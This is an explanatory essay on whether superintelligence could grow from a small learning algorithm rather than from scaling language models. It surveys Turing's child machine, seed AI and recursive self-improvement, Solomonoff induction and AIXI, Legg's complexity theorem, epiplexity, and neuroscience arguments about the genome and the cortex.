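# Could superintelligence be learned from a small starting system instead of being reached by scaling?

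## What it means to reach superintelligence from a small learner

A superintelligence is an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain. The largest AI companies are trying to build one by enlarging and refining their current kind of model, which learns mostly from human writing. A minority of researchers expect it to come from a small learning algorithm that starts with little knowledge and learns the rest, roughly as an infant does.

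Part of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would start out knowing how to do every job in the economy, or would know few of them but be able to learn any. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, has the second kind in mind. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he imagined producing a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. He added that a human being is not a general intelligence in the industry's usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. For an AI system, this means learning that goes on while the system is in use instead of stopping when training ends.

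Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain as a model for future AI, makes the same distinction in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The system he has in mind may be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency because its training never covered the subject. A day later, after reading the background and experimenting with the code, it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

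### How current systems learn

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks. A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections, and the numbers that set the strength of those connections are called parameters or weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network very large amounts of mostly human-made text and other data, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights after each error. Sutskever thinks the main strengths of pretraining are that there is a great deal of such data and that nobody has to think hard about which parts to include. Byrnes thinks the method also has a natural limit, which is what people already know.

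Next comes reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward signal. In the simplest form, the model takes thousands of actions or steps of thought to produce an answer, a grader scores the answer, and the training procedure applies that score to every step. The model learns nothing until the attempt is over. A value function, which estimates partway through how well the attempt is going, can let the model learn sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing can tell that the move was bad before the game ends. Developers increasingly use tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs and mathematical proofs. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), credits such tasks with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but notes that most of what the models know still comes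 from pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the developers freeze the weights.

Incremental scaling means steadily adding compute, data and engineering to this kind of model. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. The engineering is less visible but extensive. Sutskever says all the companies have teams that produce new practice environments for reinforcement learning. Byrnes uses the borrowed terms "scale" for the compute and "schlep" for the labour. Companies like the approach because the returns are fairly predictable, and Transformer found little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. The case for a small learner therefore needs reasons other than a failure of scaling.

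We also need to distinguish a system's seed from its content. The seed is the system before it has learned anything: its learning algorithm, its architecture (the layout of the network), its reward signal and any built-in knowledge. The content is what the system has learned. By this definition, a language model already has a small seed, because the code that defines and trains it is short compared with the billions of weights that training produces. The dissenters want to change how a system acquires its content and how much human writing or experience that requires.

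### From the child machine to seed AI

The idea dates back to the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked how to program a machine to converse so well that an interrogator could not tell it from a person. He wrote that he would be surprised if this took more than a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might write the program directly, provided they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion).

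Turing preferred to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was small enough to program easily. He estimated that teaching the machine would take about as much effort as teaching a human child. He didn't expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it.

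Two of Turing's remarks anticipate later disputes about reward and about how much to build in. He argued that if a teacher can only reward and punish, then roughly speaking the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child would have to be punished many times to learn a poem this way. Turing concluded that the machine also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a language in which to receive orders. As for how much to build in, he thought one might make the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference at the start, and he did not choose between them.

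The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the machine to be a vast artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and be taught much as a child is. It would know little at the start but would otherwise be large, and he estimated that simulating every neuron of a brain would cost around a hundred billion dollars. He also guessed, without giving a derivation, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

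Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, made the redesign central to the plan. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, he claimed the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to become more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new technology quickly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated a single seed AI becoming superintelligent in this way as the default scenario, and presented it as both the likeliest outcome and the safest assumption for planning.

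In *Self-improving AI* (2007), John Storrs Hall traced the goal of building a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely back to Turing's child machine, and reported half a century of consistent failure to achieve it. Critics called the belief that such a system could be built the "bootstrap fallacy". This history is stronger evidence against programs that rewrite themselves than against programs that learn, because neural networks have since learned a great deal from simple starting points.

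### Three versions of the idea

The claim that superintelligence could start small has at least three meanings, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026 and then founded Ineffable Intelligence, wants a learner that uses no human data. The precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess without studying human games. It learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself. Silver minimizes the content that humans contribute, but people still supply the environment and the reward, and the experience and compute can be enormous.

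Sutskever and Byrnes have in mind a learner that reads and takes instruction but learns at least as efficiently as a person. The quantities kept small are its built-in knowledge and the data it needs. It may read a whole library if one is available, but it should not need the whole internet to become competent. Byrnes expects the system to learn from people, in the loose sense in which people learn from one another. This distinguishes his proposal from Silver's, though the two can look alike because he would start from random connections and compares the system's progress to AlphaZero's. A person who does not follow what Alice has just said will notice the gap and ask her, whereas pretraining, as Byrnes describes it, teaches a model to continue the text as Alice would. Sutskever allows for more built-in knowledge, at least in people. He thinks evolution has probably given them a lot for vision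 and movement, but probably not for mathematics or programming.

Another example is Yudkowsky's seed AI, a small program that rewrites itself. The entry *Seed AI* on the discussion site LessWrong describes it as starting with "minimal intelligence" and reaching human level and beyond over many rounds of revision, so "minimal" refers to its starting ability. This is hard to reconcile with the 1999 definition, since a program that understands its own source code well enough to improve it already has a skill that takes people years to acquire. *Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 mailing-list message about the seed AI project, acknowledged the difficulty by ordering the work so that the system first works toward general intelligence and only then uses that intelligence to understand and revise its own design.

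Silver's learner and the one that Sutskever and Byrnes describe don't have to rewrite themselves, because learning can change what a system knows without changing its algorithm. Turing had already asked how a machine's rules can change if they determine everything it does. He answered that learning changes only less ambitious and more temporary rules, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws are passed and repealed. In a 2002 message, Yudkowsky made a related distinction between "weak" self-improvement, which is learning, and "strong" self-improvement, in which the improving process itself becomes more powerful.

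Byrnes cites human history as evidence that a fixed algorithm can achieve a great deal. Humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design. Patel suggested another way AI could advance without redesign, in which copies of one model learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learn, which human workers cannot do. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each improvement helps to make the next, could happen in either case. In Byrnes's account, it would come late and shorten a process that was already nearly complete.

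### The argument in five premises

With self-rewriting set aside as optional, the case for a small learner comes down to five claims:

1. A compact general learning algorithm exists.
2. Some source of experience is rich enough to teach it.
3. It can learn from that source with affordable amounts of data and compute.
4. Someone, or some AI, can find it before incremental scaling arrives at the same place.
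5. Once it works at all, it soon passes human level.

These objections have different consequences. If no such algorithm exists, or there is nothing adequate to teach it, or the process is unaffordable, then a small learner can't reach superintelligence. If scaling gets there first, the small-learner route is still possible but matters much less. If progress past human level is slow, a small learner could still become superintelligent, but without the sudden jump that worries Byrnes.

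Byrnes argues that the algorithm exists by pointing to the human cortex, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, doubts that people are such general learners. He told the publication Transformer that they may just be better at learning what matters in the human world. The question is how much of human ability comes from inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others. The economist Robin Hanson also objects, but for a different reason. In a debate with Yudkowsky that began on a blog in 2008, he argued that accumulated content matters much more than any single insight about architecture.

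Getting enough experience is mostly a problem for Silver's approach, which does without human data. A system that can read can learn from existing text, but Silver's has to learn everything from its environment and its reward, so Turing's point about how little a reward can convey applies fully. Games provide a clear win or loss after every match, but Transformer points out that much of what people and animals learn has no right answer to score.

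The resources needed depend partly on data efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Transformer compares a learner driver in Florida, who logs 50 supervised hours, with the system in Waymo's driverless cars, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The learner also needs compute, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), with hardware speed measured in FLOP per second. Byrnes expects the compute requirement to be very small. Sutskever, who is on the same side, concedes that human neurons may compute more than people think, which would make matching them harder.

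Byrnes asks readers to take the most on trust when he predicts that scaling won't reach superintelligence first. He believes that language models will never reach it, but says outright that he won't argue for this in that essay. He also responds to an objection he associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that if a much more powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. According to Transformer, it is increasingly likely that language models will cross some threshold of general intelligence before any rival can pull ahead. Language models could also find the new algorithm. Byrnes doubts that they will do so on their own, but he is not sure it matters, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

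Takeoff is the passage to superintelligence from AI that is roughly human-level, or first seen as relevant to human-level AI. Byrnes thinks the hard part is getting a system of this kind to do anything impressive, and that very little further research separates that point from superintelligence. He considers another objection in Christiano's style, that the advantages that would carry a machine past people, such as speed, size and the ability to copy itself, are also available before human level. Developers would therefore use them early to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, and progress would be spread out. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he cannot see what it would be. Sutskever does not go as far as Byrnes. He expects a gradual release under any plan, with a period of trial and error while the system learns its jobs, and he finds the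 pace of the resulting economic growth hard to predict.

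## How much a learner must know in advance, in theory

The case for a small learner assumes that a compact general learning algorithm exists. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff defined one that requires unlimited time and memory. His method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, can learn any pattern a computer program could generate. Its main built-in assumption is a preference for short programs.

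The method predicts the next bit in a stream of 0s and 1s. It considers every program that would have printed the bits seen so far and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Each program has to mark its own end, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

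Suppose the stream so far is 010101 and only three programs matter (the lengths are invented). A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever. Two 14-bit programs print 010101 and then switch, one to all 0s and the other to all 1s. The alternating program has a weight of 1/1,024, sixteen times the weight of each of the others. That program and the one that switches to 0s both predict a 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is 17/18, or about 94%. If a 0 arrives, it eliminates the program that switches to 1s, and a 1 after that would eliminate the program that switches to 0s. However long the stream alternates, some programs that change later will still fit it, but they have to specify when to change, which generally takes more bits the later the change comes.

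The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the stream comes from a program of K bits, Solomonoff's method makes at most K wrong predictions, however long the stream continues. Whenever the method is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong and are dropped. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the true program's own weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so it can halve at most K times. A similar bound covers sources with some randomness. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) prove in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to no more than K × ln 2, where K is now the complexity of the source. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 693 over the whole future.

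A few lines of mathematics can define such a capable learner because they refer to all programs without listing any. Every regularity that a program can express is a candidate from the start, and the learner only has to use the data to select the right one. The choice of programming language can still build in knowledge, since a language could have a one-bit command that prints an encyclopedia. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this constant matters over short stretches of data. If the shortest program for the data in the chosen language is longer than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors.

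### From prediction to action

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It then chooses its next action by this rule:

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\left[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

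Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and U is a universal computer running a program q of length ℓ(q). The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one possible future, the last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that, given the agent's actions, would produce both its experience so far and that future. The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect in that future. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do and pick the best action at each step. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected reward, with each possible world weighted according to the length of the programs that describe it.

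An agent is much more sensitive to its starting assumptions than a predictor is, because its choices determine what evidence it gets. Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a dogmatic prior, which comes from a language that gives a high weight to one peculiar world. That world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, the peculiar world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so experience never lowers the probability that deviating would end all reward. AIXI won't deviate as long as the policy's expected reward is above some small amount ε.

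In one example, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right. AIXI sticks to the policy and does worse than random guessing. In Leike and Hutter's construction, with ε set at 0.001, any program in the ordinary language needs only about 10 extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. For Solomonoff induction, that would raise the maximum number of errors by about 10.

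Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, but report that an earlier attempt to define a natural one failed. The problem disappears in some worlds where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. Otherwise the agent needs an additional reason to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one remedy. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does well on average in every computable world, but only by trying actions it expects to be extremely damaging. A preference for simplicity is therefore enough for an ideal predictor, but the seed of an agent also needs a way to discover what it is missing.

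### The price of a version that runs

Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI can run on a real computer. Calculating the weights exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print another bit, and no general procedure can distinguish a program that never will from one that is slow.

Leonid Levin's search method of 1973 avoids this difficulty when a computer can check whether an answer is right. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of the time proportional to 2^−ℓ. If that program finds the answer in t steps, including the check, the search takes roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. The method is itself very short, but each additional bit in the solution doubles the search time, so it is impractical for all but the shortest solutions. Finding a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a dozen characters of text, would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) steps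 even if the program itself ran in a single step. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years.

Veness, Hutter, David Silver and colleagues made AIXI practical by giving up most of its generality. Their agent considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, at most 96 in their experiments, instead of considering all programs. A technique called context tree weighting averages over all these models efficiently and favours the simpler ones. The agent also samples possible futures instead of examining them all, concentrating on the most promising actions.

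Veness and colleagues ran this agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, on a workstation and tested it on small mazes and games without telling it the rules. In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent can open a door at once or first take a small penalty to listen, which correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. It came close to the best possible score after 25,000 steps of experience. It needed 2,500 steps for a maze with a piece of cheese in it, 500,000 for noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and 5 million for a three-card version of poker.

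The hardest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The same learning method worked in every task, although the experimenters set the memory length, planning depth and amount of exploration separately for each one. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The experiment shows that a small general learner can master several tiny environments without being given the rules. However, half a million steps is a lot of experience for a game as simple as noughts and crosses, and the restriction to recent bits made the computation feasible.

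### Does a powerful predictor have to be complex?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that no computable method can be both as simple and as general as Solomonoff's. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program generates this sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each bit it predicts. The program is just the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, even with unlimited data and computing time. Solomonoff induction is an exception only because it isn't computable, so no program can run it and print the opposite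 bits.

The theorem seems to count against a small starting system, because a predictor must have the required complexity before it sees any data and can't gain it by learning. Legg applied the conclusion to reinforcement learning too, because an agent has to predict the rewards its actions will bring. He also showed that beyond a certain complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, mathematicians can't prove that a given predictor has this kind of generality, so they would have to develop such predictors mainly by experiment.

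However, the theorem applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that no physical process could produce in a reasonable time. In the same paper, Legg proved that one fixed, small predictor eventually learns any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute for all large enough n. After n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next bit. According to Legg, the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute.

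A small seed is therefore compatible with the theorem, but the predictor used in the proof is useless in practice. After only 100 bits, it would need up to about 2²⁰², or 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps. The proof also doesn't limit how many errors the predictor makes before settling on the right program. An opponent that can run a copy of a learner can still defeat it with little extra computation. In that case, the learner may need more computing time than its opponent, so more built-in knowledge isn't the only remedy.

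### Why real data are easier than random data

Another family of results, the no-free-lunch theorems, seems to rule out general learners. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no labels for some objects and has to guess the label of a new one. Of all the possible labellings that agree with what it has seen, half label the new object yes and half label it no. If every labelling is equally likely, no method can average better than 50% accuracy. People often conclude that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it.

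Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems aren't a random sample of all conceivable ones. Almost all random data are incompressible, and at most one string in about 6 × 10²⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits or more. Real data usually compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues confirmed this for a range of datasets by compressing their labels with trained neural networks.

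They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns in areas for which nobody designed them. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each column into a pixel. The resulting images had no meaningful spatial layout, but a small network built for vision still predicted the labels well. In another, the probability GPT-3 assigned to number sequences fell exponentially as the formula behind a sequence became more complex. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simple sequences much more often than complex ones.

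A learner may also need little design. Goldblum and colleagues cite a near state-of-the-art vision model whose code is only 280 characters long. They calculate that if a developer used 20,000 test examples to choose the best of 100 million candidate models, the winner's test score would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. But the 280 characters rely on PyTorch, a large library that already contains the basic operations of neural networks, and the model's knowledge comes from its training data. The example is therefore better evidence that a vision system's architecture can be short than that the whole seed can be.

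These findings weaken the argument from no-free-lunch theorems against general learners, but they don't show that one bias works equally well everywhere. Goldblum and colleagues accept that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation per input and so can't run many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

Compressible data can also be impossible to learn from in practice. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string of bits. The string has a very short description, but if the standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no efficient program can tell it from random noise, so a real learner would find nothing to learn. An ideal learner with unlimited time could recover the key.

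### Can computation alone create knowledge?

In classical information theory, which doesn't account for limits on a learner's computing power, a program that transforms data without outside input can't produce more information than the data and the program already contain together. AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and a short learning procedure, so by this measure its finished network contains almost no information beyond them.

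Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is the wrong measure for any real learner, because the classical definitions assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could immediately work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. For anyone else, having the rules is very different from having the results of thousands of hours of computation.

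They propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a learner can extract from data within a given computing budget. Among all programs that can run within a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data X once P has made its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the winning program. The second term measures what still looks random to the learner. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability does as well as anything can. An endlessly repeating pattern also has almost none. Data score highly when a long program, full of learned regularities, pays for its length with better predictions.

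Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers started rows of 64 cells in random states, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

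Rule 15 produced a simple repeating pattern, which the model learned almost immediately. Rule 30 produced behaviour so irregular that the model made no progress. On rule 54, the model improved slowly throughout training and extracted much more structure than from either of the others. The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so the difference came from the kind of behaviour they produced.

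Finzi and colleagues have shown how a closed system can give a limited learner something new to learn. They proved that high-epiplexity data exist, but the proof guarantees only that the amount of structure can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, which is much less than their experiments suggest. In the experiments, they estimated epiplexity from how neural networks learn, because searching through all programs is infeasible. They also warn that structure learned from one source may not help with a particular task elsewhere.

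The most important factor for a learner without human data is whether its starting rules determine what it needs to know. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, so a learner can find good moves with enough computation. But no amount of computation on those rules will reveal the boiling point of a new compound or what a particular customer wants. A learner has to get such facts from the world or from someone who already knows them.

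## What the human brain and genome show

Solomonoff induction shows that a very general learner can have a short definition, but no computer can run it. Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that a practical one exists. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the units all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start with random connections. His weaker claim, which doesn't depend on this, is that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small.

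Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with that one brain design developed everything from farming to rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Someone who wants to operate a new kind of robot by remote control can work out how to do it and improve quickly within a few hours, without a redesigned brain.

Human achievements prove that some physical system can learn to do these things, but they don't show how complicated that system is or how much it knows before it starts learning.

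### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs and roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each base pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. The genome also encodes the rest of the body. If a tenth of it specified the brain, that would be 80 megabytes.

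An adult human brain has far more connections than the genome could list. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) estimates that it has about 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even without the strength of each connection. The tiny worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, and its genome could hold a complete wiring diagram many times over.

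Large language models are also much bigger than the genome. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times the genome's size. But those weights are learned content, so the genome, which is part of a seed, should be compared with the program that defines and trains a model. By that standard, the genome is large. Eighty megabytes is about two million lines of code at 40 characters a line, and more than half of the billion bits that Turing thought would be enough for an adult mind. The brain's seed could therefore be very complicated, even though it is tiny compared with what it grows into.

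Even 80 megabytes is only a rough guide to the length of an equivalent computer program. The genome relies on a living cell to read it and an embryo to carry out its instructions, and a programmer might have to write code for some of what the cell and embryo do. But the programmer could leave out all the instructions for making neurons from proteins and keeping them alive.

Byrnes gives a separate reason to expect a simple algorithm in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay he last revised in January 2026. He argues that a learner that can invent quantum mechanics must rely on very general regularities, such as the fact that things are often made of other things. He can't see how a mass of special-purpose machinery shaped by life in the ancestral environment could invent it. He admits that the architecture and settings may be complicated, citing a 2016 map that divides the cortex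 into 180 areas, but he thinks researchers could copy such details from the neuroscience literature.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't list the connections in a large brain, so it must contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, although the grid wouldn't do anything interesting.

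Zador starts from the same arithmetic as Byrnes but reaches a very different conclusion. He thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning algorithms explain little of it. Suppose one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally able, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it makes adults more capable than they would otherwise be, for instance when the locations of fruit trees change from one generation to the next.

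On this view, evolution is an outer learning process that has already learned regularities from the lives of many ancestors, and each animal's own learning starts from the result. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, which would help explain why it takes so much data. Zador also suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because it forces evolution to keep general rules and discard details. Genomes can be much larger than ours. The marbled lungfish's, for example, is more than 40 times as long.

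In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a small "genome" could specify a network that works before it has learned anything. Their "genome" was a small network that generated the weights of a larger one. Given labels for two neurons, it output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its approximation as the large network's new starting point. They repeated this cycle many times, including 500 times for handwritten digits.

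The digit-reading network had 636,010 parameters. A genome of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller, produced a network that identified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. With only 613 parameters in the genome, the score was still 79%. On a harder test, which used small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and cats, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent with a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

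However, the compressed networks didn't learn faster. On the photographs, they started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a network that started from random weights. They inherited skill at the task, whereas the case for a small learner depends on a better ability to learn.

Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A genome evolved on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. One evolved on the photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights of a trained network worked just as well, but required 92 times as many parameters. In another experiment, a simulated cheetah that started from a compressed network ran normally, while uncompressed learners often slid along on their chins or backs. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, the cheetah that started from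 a compressed network adapted faster than one that inherited a full set of trained weights.

In a newer experiment, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues built memory networks from copies of a single module, adding a copy each time the task became harder. One task was to report whether the number of 1s among the last few bits was odd or even. Each new module of 80 neurons needs 6,400 connections from the module before it. Training those connections directly adds parameters with every module, but a small genome that generates them stays almost the same size. The generated networks also withstood random changes to their connections better when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons.

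These compression factors are well below the 600,000 that the human brain would require, and the tasks are very simple. Shuvaev and colleagues also had to train the full-sized network to find its compact description, so they still had to search at full size. Hamidi and colleagues trained the small genome directly, but they had to generate the full set of connections and run the network on the task to get an error signal. Even so, a 613-parameter genome was enough to produce a network that recognizes digits. This shows that a very small genome can pass on a specific skill, so the size of the human genome doesn't prove that the brain starts out blank.

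### What a newborn brain already contains

Many animals can do complicated things with little or no learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and Zador reports that pups raised by foster mothers of the other species dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, a paper on how growth rules could encode such abilities, gives the example of human fetuses recognizing face-like shapes.

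Byrnes accepts that animals have complex innate behaviour but attributes it to a small part of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he argues that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the brain's volume, produce nothing useful until they have learned to, while the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and directly triggers another circuit that makes them run away. A colt's first steps could likewise come from the brainstem, whether or not its cortex has learned anything yet.

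In Byrnes's account, the parts of the brain that learn from scratch still have innate rules for changing connections, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his definition. To show that the seed is simple, Byrnes therefore needs the further claim that the cortex is uniform.

Experiments on newborns haven't settled the matter. Scientists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. Even if a behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it. A three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and learning could begin in the womb. It is also hard to tell which part of the brain produces a behaviour. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who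 argued in a 2023 paper that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond.

Zador's best examples for the cortex and related regions combine innate structure with learned content. A patch of cortex specialises in faces, and people who lose it have permanent trouble processing them, but everyone has to learn which faces belong to whom. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to form a map of the space, and the map's content depends on where the pups are. Byrnes could count this readiness to form maps as part of the learning algorithm. He and Zador would then disagree about how many such specialised aids to learning there are, and how much human ability depends on them.

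The adult cortex provides some support for the idea that it runs the same learning algorithm throughout. Broadly similar tissue handles vision, sound, movement, language and planning, and Zador agrees that the wiring for vision closely resembles the wiring for hearing. One algorithm could produce such different abilities from different inputs, as transformers do when trained on text, images or music. Byrnes also notes that the three-layered parts of the cortex shade gradually into the six-layered parts, which would be odd if they ran unrelated algorithms.

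Some infants recover fully from brain damage, which suggests that human intelligence doesn't need every detail of the usual layout. The surviving tissue could have had similar innate structure, though, so recovery doesn't show that it started out random. The cerebellum provides a better argument for a random start. Its 50 billion granule cells combine incoming signals in many different ways, and Byrnes finds it hard to believe that the genome specifies each of their connections. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the granule cells combine signals at random, the cells that receive their output have to learn how to use it.

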